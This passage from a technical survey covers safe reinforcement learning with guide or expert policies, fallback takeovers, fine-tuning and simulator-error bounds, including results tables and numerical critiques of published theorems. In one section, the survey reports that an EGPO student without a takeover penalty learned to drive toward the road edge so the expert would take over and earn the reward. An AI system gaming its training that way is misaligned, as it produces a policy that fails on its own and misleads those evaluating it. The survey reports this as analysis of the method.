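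Under linear decay, the guide chooses every action at first, and its share falls by a constant amount after each round of training. Early in training, the algorithm usually picks between the guide and the student at each step, and later it usually picks once per episode. Halfway through the schedule, the probability of picking once per episode and the probability of picking the student are both one half, so the student controls a quarter of all episodes from start to finish, whether or not it has learned to be safe.

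Under the control switch, the student starts every episode. After the first step with a positive cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. This rule needs no schedule, because a student that makes fewer mistakes keeps control for longer.

The switch acts only after a violation, so it can limit later violations but not prevent the first. Suppose the limit is 5 violations per episode and the guide commits 3 on average after taking over. A student that commits a violation in every episode then stays within the limit, at an average of 4. If the task forbids violations altogether, the same student fails in every episode. The switch would suit a robot that may brush against a few soft markers per run, but not a car that must never hit a pedestrian.

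The guide also has to start from wherever the student went wrong, and the transfer theorem gives little information about the guide's cost from that point. If the robot needs ten more steps to get out of a hazard, the episode's total cost is at least 11.

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the opposite order. The guide starts the episode and the learner finishes it, and the guide's part shrinks as their combined performance improves. This lets the learner practice close to the goal, but the guide doesn't take back control if the learner gets into trouble. By contrast, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) passes control to an expert when predicted risk exceeds an adaptive threshold.

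### Learning from the guide's actions

If the student touches a hazard at step 20 of a 1,000-step episode, the guide takes over and chooses the remaining 980 actions. Training on such data can make the critics diverge, because they have to estimate the value of the student's policy from actions the student would rarely take.

SaGui stores the two policies' steps separately and draws 25% of its training data from the guide's and 75% from the student's. It also multiplies the training loss for each step by a clipped importance weight:

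$$w = \min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{\pi_s(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)},\; 0.1\Big),\; 2\Big),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the student and $\pi_b$ is the policy that chose the action. The student's own steps have a weight of 1. If the guide chose an action with probability 0.5 and the student would choose it with probability 0.02, the ratio is 0.04 and the clip raises it to 0.1. If the probabilities are 0.1 for the guide and 0.9 for the student, the clip lowers the ratio from 9 to 2.

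Clipping keeps a few steps with huge weights from dominating training, but it introduces a bias because actions the student would never take still count a little. Even the exact ratio would correct only for the choice of action, not for the guide's tendency to visit different states than the student.

### SaGui's results in Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on navigation tasks in the Safety Gym simulator. The robot senses the directions of nearby objects but not its own location. It earns reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and each unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

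| Environment | Robot | Things to avoid | What moves between episodes | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Neither goal nor hazard | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | Goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Goal, hazards and vase | 25 |

Each method ran with ten random seeds. Only SaGui with the control switch and EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization) stayed safe throughout training in all three environments. EGPO had the advantage of an expert already trained on the target task, but SaGui's student soon earned similar rewards.

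"Safe" here means average cost stayed within the limit. In the dynamic environment, a limit of 25 allows violations on 2.5% of steps. The results also exclude violations during the guide's training, which took place in the controlled setting.

Linear decay did not keep training safe in the two harder environments. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student had too little data of its own early on. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimization, which restricts how far each update can change the policy) started from scratch and exceeded the safety limit early in training. In the dynamic environment, they never became safe.

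Yang and colleagues also pre-trained both algorithms with the movement bonus instead of the task reward, then continued training them on the target task. These agents had the goal reading from the start, unlike SaGui's guide. Pre-training still didn't keep them safe, and sometimes it made the final policy worse. The main exception was CPO in the static environment, where pre-training greatly improved the final policy.

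Two ablations in the static environment separate the contributions of guide and student. When only the guide acted, training was safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and effective. Like any offline learner, it could not correct its estimates by acting. When only the student acted, it eventually learned a policy about as good as the one learned with full SaGui, but it exceeded the cost limit early in training. That student still had the imitation bonus, so the bonus alone wasn't enough to make early training safe.

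EGPO kept the robot safe while its expert could take over, but its student was unsafe when acting alone. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues changed the method by making the expert take over after an unsafe action and removing the penalty on takeovers that its inventors had found essential.

### An expert that can take over too often

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents EGPO, a method designed for simulated cars in MetaDrive. The student proposes an action, and if the expert would choose that action with a probability below a threshold $\eta$, the expert takes over before the car acts on it.

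The student could exploit this rule. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty on takeovers, the student learned to steer straight for the edge of the road. During training, the expert took over and drove to the destination, so the student collected the reward. In tests without the expert, the student drove off the road every time. A SaGui student has less to gain from provoking a takeover, since the guide has no information about where the goal is.

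With the penalty in place, EGPO trained a student in about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. The test results are for 50 unfamiliar road layouts, with no expert to take over:

| Policy | Success rate | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO student | 85% | 0.56 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 43% | 1.03 |
| Imitation of the expert | 57% | 0.13 |

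The student succeeded about as often as the expert, with less than half the safety cost. Plain imitation had an even lower cost, but the car drove at only 15 kilometers per hour, compared with 28 for EGPO. During training, EGPO's cost was almost zero. However, the expert had needed its own long training run, and students with weaker experts had higher costs in training and performed worse.

Peng and colleagues also derive a bound on the expected discounted number of failures during training:

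$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest probability, in any state, that the expert's next action is unsafe, and $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the rule accepts.

A simpler and stronger argument applies if the car has only a few possible actions. The expert chooses any particular unsafe action with probability at most $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is below $\eta$, the rule therefore rejects every unsafe proposal, so only the expert's own actions can cause a failure.

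But EGPO's cars have continuous controls, for which the bound can fail. Suppose a steering command can be any number from 0 to 1, the expert chooses uniformly, and only commands between 0.500 and 0.501 cause a failure. Then $\epsilon = 0.001$. Every command has a probability density of 1, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the rule accepts them all and $K = 1$. A student that always chooses commands in the dangerous range fails at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted number of failures is 100, while the bound is 12. A real expert would probably give dangerous commands a much lower density, which may be why training went well in practice.

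Taking over whenever the two policies disagree can also keep the student from completing maneuvers the teacher wouldn't choose. In an example from *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the student tries to overtake a slow car but the teacher would stay behind it, so the teacher takes over every time and the student never completes an overtake. Under the paper's method, TS2C (teacher-student shared control), the teacher takes over only if its own action has a clearly higher estimated return, or if the estimates are too uncertain. In driving tests with mediocre and poor teachers, TS2C students outperformed their teachers, while EGPO students stayed close to their teachers' level.

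### Why not just fine-tune the guide?

A simpler approach would be to copy the guide's network and keep training it on the new task. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) show one way this can fail in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They pre-trained a simulated robot arm to pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. In the new task, the arm had to do two unfamiliar jobs before these, starting with hammering in a nail. While it was learning the early jobs, it forgot the later ones, and ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch.

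The success rate on the whole sequence rose to 80% when training replayed states from pre-training and penalized the new policy for departing from the old one in those states. A KL penalty failed when it was computed only in states the new policy visited, because it also pulled the arm toward the old policy's useless output during the unfamiliar jobs. In the game NetHack, where the old policy was fairly good from the start, this second kind of penalty worked best.

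These experiments measured only skill, but safe behavior could disappear in the same way. A robot that practices for a long time in an open hallway may lose its caution around puddles before it reaches one. SaGui prevents this loss in the guide by keeping it as a separate, frozen network. *FOSP* (2024) uses a similar remedy. It reports that fine-tuning a safe offline policy often initially lowers performance and causes constraint violations, so it trains a new policy that gradually learns from a frozen copy of the old one.

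Fine-tuning can also leave the agent too cautious. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) takes a policy and critics trained with CPQ and continues training them online. In a task where a ball circles inside a boundary, the cost stayed far below the limit of 20, but the reward was lower than with training from scratch.

Chen and colleagues blame the inherited critics and the Lagrange multiplier. CPQ's inflated cost estimates for unfamiliar actions make the agent less likely to try them online. Offline training also provides no suitable starting value for the multiplier. Their method, Marvel, re-estimates the old policy's value from the recordings before online training, then uses a faster controller to adjust the multiplier. In the ball task, Marvel soon reached a much higher reward within the cost limit.

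Fine-tuning does help in some cases. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) moved a CPO policy from a button-pressing task to a navigation task with similar hazards, where it learned faster than a policy trained from scratch. The method also has a network that predicts how many steps away the next unsafe event is. Transferring and fine-tuning that network as well improved compliance with the cost limit. Whether fine-tuning helps probably depends on how similar the two tasks are and which parts of the agent are transferred.

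### A guide for lane changes

SRATRL (safety-regulated adaptive transfer reinforcement learning) applies SaGui's approach to highway driving. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), including SaGui's first author, Qisong Yang, describe it in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*. The guide, which they call a teacher, learns in a simpler highway simulation with a reward for distance traveled. The student then has to move to the rightmost lane in traffic while keeping up its speed.

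The cost measures how closely the car follows or precedes another:

$$c = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{1.2\,v}\Big),$$

with the gap in meters and the speed $v$ in meters per second. At 20 meters per second, any gap below 24 meters has a cost, and a gap of 12 meters costs 0.5. A collision is not part of the cost. It lowers the reward instead and ends the episode.

As in SaGui, the student starts each episode, and if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. A short gap usually comes before a collision, so the teacher can prevent a crash even though it takes over only after a cost.

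The threshold changes during training:

$$\tau \leftarrow \min\big(\tau_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \tau + 0.5\,(u^* - u))\big),$$

where $u$ is the recent share of steps on which the teacher acted and $u^*$ is a reference share. With $u^* = 0.05$, the best of the four values that Huang and colleagues tried, and $u = 0.25$, the threshold falls by 0.1.

When $u$ is above the reference share, the threshold falls, which makes takeovers more frequent and raises $u$ further. When $u$ is below it, the threshold rises toward its maximum and takeovers become rarer, so the reference share is a tipping point. The teacher intervenes at even a very small cost until the student rarely needs help, and then largely stops intervening. This order is reasonable, but it makes it harder to correct a student that gets worse late in training, because the threshold falls again only if takeovers become frequent while it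 is high. The cost never exceeds 1, so a maximum threshold of 1 would rule out takeovers.

SRATRL's other two components closely follow SaGui. The critic's learning target includes $\lambda \ln \pi_T(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, so the critic assigns higher values to actions the teacher would also choose. The method also weights the teacher's steps by the clipped ratio of the student's action probability to the teacher's. Huang and colleagues state that this weighting is not an unbiased importance correction. Unlike SaGui, SRATRL ties the proportion of teacher data in each training batch to the takeover rate, so the proportion shrinks as the student improves.

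### Crashes in simulated and recorded traffic

Huang and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps and tested it with several random seeds, for 100 episodes each. The table shows results in medium-density traffic, and the last column shows results on traffic recorded on US Highway 101. The crash ratio is the fraction of episodes that end in a collision.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Crash ratio | Crash ratio, recorded traffic |
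|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 0.01 | – |
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 0.75 | – |
| SRATRL student | 47.34 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| EGPO | 44.55 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 44.62 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 42.54 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 43.57 | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The student received over 50% more reward than its teacher at less than half the cost, with the same crash ratio. It also crashed a fifth as often as PPO-Lagrangian, which had no teacher. Fine-tuning did better here than in SaGui's experiments, with fewer crashes than either method that started from scratch.

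The advantage over fine-tuning almost disappears on recorded traffic, where SRATRL's crash ratio was 0.09 and the fine-tuned teacher's was 0.10. Establishing a difference that small would take several thousand test episodes per method. SRATRL's crash ratio was also nine times as high as in simulated medium traffic. Part of the increase may come from the replay, since the other cars follow their recorded paths and can't brake for the student.

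Huang and colleagues also removed components of SRATRL, starting with the adaptive threshold, which they replaced with a fixed intervention setting. These are the crash ratios in simulated traffic:

| Method | Light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SRATRL | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fixed intervention, with teacher-shaped values and weights | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Fixed intervention, with weights only | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
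| Fixed intervention only | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no teacher | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, no teacher | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

With fixed intervention alone, the student crashed in 34–39% of episodes, several times as often as students that never had a teacher. Even with the teacher-shaped values and the weights, fixed intervention led to more crashes than PPO-Lagrangian. A teacher can evidently make the final student less safe. One likely reason is that the student gets little practice in dangerous situations when the teacher always handles them, and it also has trouble learning from the teacher's very different actions.

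The cost signal barely reflects this. In medium traffic, the student with fixed intervention alone had an average cost of 0.75, less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's 1.69, but it crashed almost five times as often. Since a crash ends the episode, a car that crashes early has little time to accumulate cost.

### A bound on reward, not on safety

Huang and colleagues prove that the acting policy $\pi_b$, which mixes teacher and student, has an expected return close to the teacher's:

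$$|J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_T)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{-\ln\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest reward per step, and $\delta$ is the lowest probability the student gives to any action in any state. The effective intervention coefficient $\omega$ is the share of the disagreement between student and teacher that occurs while the teacher is in control. If they disagree equally everywhere, $\omega$ is the teacher's share of the steps, with early steps counting more because of discounting.

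With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about $30{,}300\,(1-\omega)$. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no two returns can differ by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if $\omega$ exceeds about 0.997. SRATRL is designed to reduce takeovers, so $\omega$ is likely to be far lower for most of training. If the teacher acts on 5% of steps and the disagreement is evenly spread, the bound is about 28,800.

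The proof uses the minimum probability $\delta$ to limit the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. With $\delta = 0.01$, that limit is about 3.03, which adds nothing because the sum can never exceed 2. The assumption also requires the student, in every state, to keep at least a 1% chance of every action, including a lane change into the car beside it.

A much tighter bound would not necessarily be better, because it would limit how far the student's return can rise above the teacher's as well as how far it can fall below. SRATRL is useful largely because its student gets a much higher return than the teacher.

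The theorem bounds reward but not cost, and Huang and colleagues state that it does not guarantee compliance with the cost limit. The same proof would work for cost, which also lies between 0 and 1 here, but the bound would be just as loose.

Xue and colleagues, whose lemma Huang and colleagues use, do bound the cost of TS2C's acting policy:

$$C(\pi_b) \le C(\pi_T) + \frac{(1-\omega)\,\xi}{\kappa\,(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\pi_b) - J(\pi_T)}{\kappa}.$$

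$C$ is the expected discounted cost, $\xi$ is the loss of value that triggers a takeover, and $\kappa$ is the weight on cost when the method compares the two policies' actions. The last term grows with the acting policy's reward, so the safety guarantee weakens as the student outperforms its teacher by more. If $\kappa = 1$ and the acting policy earns 17 more reward than the teacher, about the gap between SRATRL's student and its teacher, the bound allows at least 17 more cost.

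## Falling back on a safe policy before harm occurs

Some methods switch to a safe policy when they predict danger, whereas SaGui switches only after the first cost. The prediction must come early enough for the safe policy to avoid the violation.

### When a takeover succeeds

Suppose a car is driving at 20 meters per second toward a stopped truck and can brake at 8 meters per second squared, so it needs 25 meters to stop. A predictor that flags every collision less than one second away is never wrong, but it flags this one when the truck is 20 meters away, too late for braking to prevent it.

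Switching to the safe policy (the fallback) prevents harm only if the fallback can avoid a violation from the state in which it takes over. Let $K$ be the set of states from which the fallback never causes a violation. $K$ is usually smaller than the set of feasible states. For example, if the car can still avoid the truck by swerving but not by braking, and its fallback only brakes, the state is feasible but outside $K$.

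The following rule then keeps the car safe, however bad the student is. The student may act only if its action causes no violation and every state that could follow is in $K$. Otherwise the fallback acts. A car that starts in $K$ stays there because both the student's permitted actions and the fallback's actions keep it in $K$.

The rule has to check whether the car could still stop after the student's next action. At a gap of 34 meters the car could still stop with 9 meters to spare, but if the student holds its speed for another half second, the gap shrinks to 24 meters, which is too short. So the fallback must take over at 34 meters. It must take over earlier when the braking distance is uncertain. If the road might be wet and braking might be limited to 4 meters per second squared, stopping could take 50 meters, and the fallback has to act at any gap below 60 meters. Once the car has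 learned that the road is dry, the student can keep control until the gap is 35 meters.

### Three designs from 2020

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic teacher that supervises a student using a library of reset controllers. When the student enters a danger zone, one of these controllers returns it to a safe state. The choice of controller affects how fast the student learns, so the teacher learns from earlier students which one to use at each stage of training. The method assumes that someone has already defined each danger zone wide enough for its controller to return the student to safety.

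Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, transferred a safety critic instead. Their method, SQRL, first trains the critic in a setting where failures do no harm, to estimate the discounted probability of a later failure. In the target task, the robot samples several actions from its policy, discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold $\epsilon$, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. SQRL has no separate fallback policy, so the critic has to estimate the risk of taking an action and then continuing with the filtered policy. A critic trained on data from an untrained policy would overestimate the risk of careful actions, because reckless actions followed them in the data. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent runs of the filtered policy.

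In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practiced at 0.3 meters per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, a third as often as with ordinary soft actor-critic. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method tested, but ordinary soft actor-critic did the task better. Raising the threshold $\epsilon$ made the agent less cautious. In the navigation task, it walked around the pits at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and went straight between them at $\epsilon = 0.2$.

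Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the risk of failure stays below $\epsilon$ under four assumptions: the critic is exact, the pretraining data cover everything the robot later encounters, any transition into failure has a probability of either zero or more than $\epsilon$, and every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state. The last assumption is too weak. It holds for a car on ice that is about to hit a truck, even if braking is the best option and works only one time in a hundred, so that every action carries at least a 99% risk of failure. The proof requires an action whose long-run risk is below $\epsilon$, which is the same as the takeover condition.

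Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a separate fallback policy in *Recovery RL*. A task policy, trained to maximize reward, proposes each action. If the safety critic's risk estimate for that action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to lower the estimate acts instead. The critic and the recovery policy are both first trained on recordings that include violations. For a task in which a simulated gripper lifts one block without toppling the others, the recordings contained 20,000 steps with 363 violations, though 1,000 steps also worked well.

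When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had led to the result. Without this relabeling, the task policy rarely succeeded because it could not learn which proposals trigger a takeover.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method's ratio of successes to violations during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a physical surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. They also recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened.

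In the maze, even an exact critic would flag an inevitable collision at most two steps ahead. The critic discounts future violations by a factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ per step, so a collision that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has an estimated risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.5$, the estimated risk is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ two steps before the collision, which is above the threshold of 0.15, but $0.5^3 = 0.125$ three steps before, which is below it.

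| Task | Longest warning of a certain violation | Violations with the recovery policy already active |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 steps | 86% |
| Maze, from images | 5 steps | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 6 steps | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 8 steps | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 5 steps | 0% |

When nearly all violations happen under the recovery policy, the critic has noticed the danger but the takeover has failed, either because it came too late or because the recovery policy was poor. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. (The surgical robot used a simpler recovery policy than the other tasks in the table, which planned with a learned model.)

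Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging because the robot could call a human supervisor instead. But a supervisor called two steps before a collision has no more time than the recovery policy. Two steps would also be too few for the car, which covers 20 meters in that time and needs 25. A higher $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives earlier warnings, but when they raised it too far, the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

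### How SOOPER decides when to fall back

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER (safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in RL), a method that calculates when the fallback should take over based on what the fallback would do next. The fallback, which the paper calls the prior, is a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. During training in the target task, SOOPER learns a dynamics model, an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state. The average of their outputs is the model's prediction, and their disagreement $\sigma_n(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty of that prediction in episode $n$.

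The student may take action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost of the episode so far and $d$ the cost limit. The pessimistic estimate $Q_n$ is the predicted cost of taking $a_t$ now and following the prior from then on, plus a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda_p \|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

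Suppose $d = 5$, the episode has accumulated a cost of 2, and $\gamma^t = 0.8$. The model predicts a further cost of 1.5, and the uncertainty penalty adds 2.5. The total is $2 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$, which exceeds $d$, so the prior acts. After more training, as when the car has learned that the road is dry, the penalty is only 1, the total is 4, and the student may act in the same situation.

### Why imagined trajectories end early

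The student trains on trajectories generated by the dynamics model, so it can try any action without causing real harm. Each trajectory ends as soon as an action fails the safety test, and the student then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior's return from that state.

Suppose a shortcut would earn 10 in total but fails the test halfway. By then the student has collected 3, and the prior would earn another 4 from there. A longer route passes every test and earns 8. If the imagined trajectory continued to the end, the student would learn to take the shortcut, but on the real car it would collect only 7 because the prior would take over. If the imagined trajectory ends at the failed test, the shortcut is worth 7 in imagination too, so the student learns the longer route.

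EGPO needed an extra penalty to stop its student from provoking takeovers. In SOOPER, the final reward discourages them, with no penalty to tune. This reward also turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so the student needs no Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues let imagined trajectories continue past failed tests, the student's costs remained high on two tasks. The student triggered the prior less and less often when the trajectories ended at failed tests.

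The student also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. At first the best policy may fail the test because the model has little data about the states that policy visits. Data from those states shrink the uncertainty penalty, so more policies pass. Unlike SWEET and ActSafe, which explore before they pursue a task, SOOPER does both at once, so the student earns task reward while it explores.

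### The two theorems

The theory rests on these assumptions:

- Each step adds independent Gaussian noise to the next state.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, so a small change in the state or action changes them by at most a known multiple of its size.
- The dynamics belong to a class of functions defined by a bounded kernel (a measure of similarity between situations), and their complexity is below a known bound. This is what allows the model to generalize from limited data.
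- The model is calibrated. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within its error bars for every state and action, in every episode.
- The prior is a Gaussian policy, cut off at the edges of the action range, that meets the cost limit under all dynamics consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. From every state, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.

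The safety theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost is within the limit in every training episode.

The regret theorem bounds the reward lost during training, where regret is the total amount by which expected returns fall short of the best safe policy's. The theorem also requires that the best safe policy be strictly below the cost limit and never concentrate its actions too sharply. Over $N$ episodes, the regret is then at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, as it does when the dynamics are very smooth, the average regret per episode tends to zero.

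SOOPER may never find the optimal policy if the prior incurs a higher cost than that policy in some states. Wendl and colleagues note that SOOPER then converges to the best policy that the prior can safely back up.

The constants in both theorems are far too large for practical use. The safety theorem sets the penalty weight $\lambda_p$ to 2,970 for a four-dimensional state, costs and kernel values of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, a noise level of 0.1 and error bars of one standard deviation. With that weight, a model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step adds about 300 to the estimated total cost, three times the highest possible total. The regret bound contains a factor of roughly $10^{86}$ if the action is one number between $-1$ and $1$ and the prior's standard deviation is 0.1. The factor is this large because the proof relies on the prior occasionally trying every action that the best policy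 might take.

### A gap in the safety proof

The safety theorem also fails when the dynamics are random, which its first assumption allows. The test counts only costs that have already occurred, so it misses risks the student took that happened to cause no cost.

Suppose the cost limit is $d = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Driving fast carries a 4% chance per step of a crash with a cost of 10, while the prior drives slowly and incurs no cost. Even with a perfect model, the estimated cost of one fast step is $0.99 \times 0.04 \times 10 \approx 0.40$, which is below the limit, so the step is allowed. If the car doesn't crash, its accumulated cost is still zero, so the next fast step is allowed too. A student that drives fast until it crashes has an expected discounted cost of about 8, which is 16 times the limit.

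The mistake is in the case where the prior takes over. The proof averages the prior's future cost over all outcomes of the student's last action, including the lucky ones after which the student stays in control. It also assumes that the prior then keeps control for the rest of the episode, but the theorem's rule tests the student's action again at every step. Neither problem arises if both the environment and the prior are deterministic.

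A possible fix is to deduct the risk an action adds from the student's budget as soon as the student takes it, whatever happens next. The first fast step would use 0.40 of the budget, and the second would fail the test. The expected cost of the episode equals the prior's expected cost plus the expected sum of these deductions, so capping the sum keeps the expected cost within the limit.

### Results in simulation and on a race car

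Wendl and colleagues trained priors for five simulated tasks under altered physics, for example with a different pole length or friction, and then continued training under the true physics. They compared SOOPER with two standard constrained learners and with SAILR, an earlier method with a fallback. Each method started from the same prior and ran with five random seeds. SOOPER's average cost, usually estimated from 128 episodes, stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also stayed within the limit. The gap in the proof therefore did not lead to average costs above the limit in these experiments, perhaps because model uncertainty made the test stricter than it would be with a perfect model.

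SOOPER also stayed within the limit when balancing a pole using only camera images, and when its prior came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task. Adding random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between $-1$ and $1$ did not make it unsafe, even though the priors were trained without disturbances.

Another test used a navigation task with a goal half the usual size. A student that started as a copy of the prior was safe whether its fallback was the prior or simple braking, but it learned much faster with the prior. Students that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, even with the prior as their fallback. Much of the prior's value here evidently came from giving the student a good starting point.

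The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. Starting from a prior trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout training, again with five seeds. It also improved safely on a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car. Those steps were recorded while the simulator-trained prior drove the car, so the second experiment still depended on the simulator.

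The cost of hitting a tire is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a car can touch a tire gently and still stay within the limit.

### Which assumptions can an engineer check?

An engineer can check some of this before training. They can run the prior on the real system to measure its average cost from ordinary starting states, though the prior may cause harm during the run. They can also check recorded data to see whether the noise looks Gaussian, though this seems to matter little in practice.

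Calibration is harder to check. One can count how often the true next state falls within the model's error bars, and widen the bars if it falls outside too often, but only for states the car has visited. The takeover test matters most when the student takes unfamiliar actions, and the ensemble's networks may all make the same mistake about those actions. The prior's cost cannot be checked from every state either, because the car has not visited them all.

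No finite amount of data can confirm the smoothness constants or the complexity bound, because the dynamics could always change abruptly between two measurements. In the race car experiment, the cost isn't even continuous, since it jumps from zero when the car touches a tire. SOOPER still worked, so smoothness is apparently not essential, but the theorem can't explain why the car was safe.

### Protecting reward instead of safety

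*Conservative exploration* also falls back on a known policy, but does so to protect the agent's expected reward. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that the agent's total expected reward never fall below a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what a known baseline policy would have earned by then. Before each episode, their algorithm computes an optimistic policy and checks whether the requirement would still hold after running it. If not, the agent runs the baseline for the whole episode.

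Suppose the baseline earns 100 per episode and $\alpha = 0.1$. After nine baseline episodes the agent has earned 900, the minimum required after ten. It can therefore meet the requirement even if it crashes and earns nothing in the tenth episode. SOOPER instead applies its cost limit to each episode separately, so nine low-cost episodes don't allow the agent to exceed the limit in the tenth.

The older condition is stricter than SOOPER's in how it treats luck. It counts the expected reward of the policies the agent has run, so a lucky outcome gives the agent no extra freedom, whereas a SOOPER student that took a risk and was lucky may take another.

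Garcelon and colleagues also recognize the takeover problem. Exploration can leave the agent in a state from which even the baseline earns little reward for a while, so they advise extra caution before departing from the baseline. But their algorithm, like other conventional ones, assumes that the agent can recover from any state, which is false if, for example, it wrecks a car.

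## How accurate the simulator and how complete the data must be

SaGui's transfer theorem requires a simulator that is exact in everything that affects safety, but real simulators are only approximate. A small error in each predicted step can become a large error in total cost over many steps.

### How one-step errors add up

Suppose the simulator has the right costs but slightly wrong transition probabilities, $\tilde P$ instead of $P$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event. Let this distance be at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action. For a fixed policy, write $V(s)$ for the expected discounted cost from state $s$ in the real environment and $\tilde V(s)$ for the same quantity in the simulator. The present step costs the same in both, so the values differ only through the next state:

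$$V(s) - \tilde V(s) = \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[\sum_{s'} (P - \tilde P)(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') + \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(V(s') - \tilde V(s')\big)\Big].$$

If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The sum with $P - \tilde P$ is therefore at most $\epsilon\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The other sum is the error from later steps, which can't exceed $\Delta$, the largest gap between $V$ and $\tilde V$ in any state. So $\Delta \le \gamma\,(\epsilon\, c_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \Delta)$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

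$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, this is 9.9. A guide would need a cost of 0.1 or less in the simulator to guarantee a cost of at most 10 in reality. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1%, the bound guarantees nothing because it is above 100, the highest possible discounted cost.

This is a worst case, but some environments come close to it. Suppose a robot never incurs a cost while driving in the simulator, but on each real step it has a 0.1% chance of sliding into a ditch, where it stays and incurs a cost of 1 per step. Its expected discounted cost is 9.0. If the robot can drive out of the ditch after one step, the cost is only about 0.1, although the simulator's error $\epsilon$ is the same.

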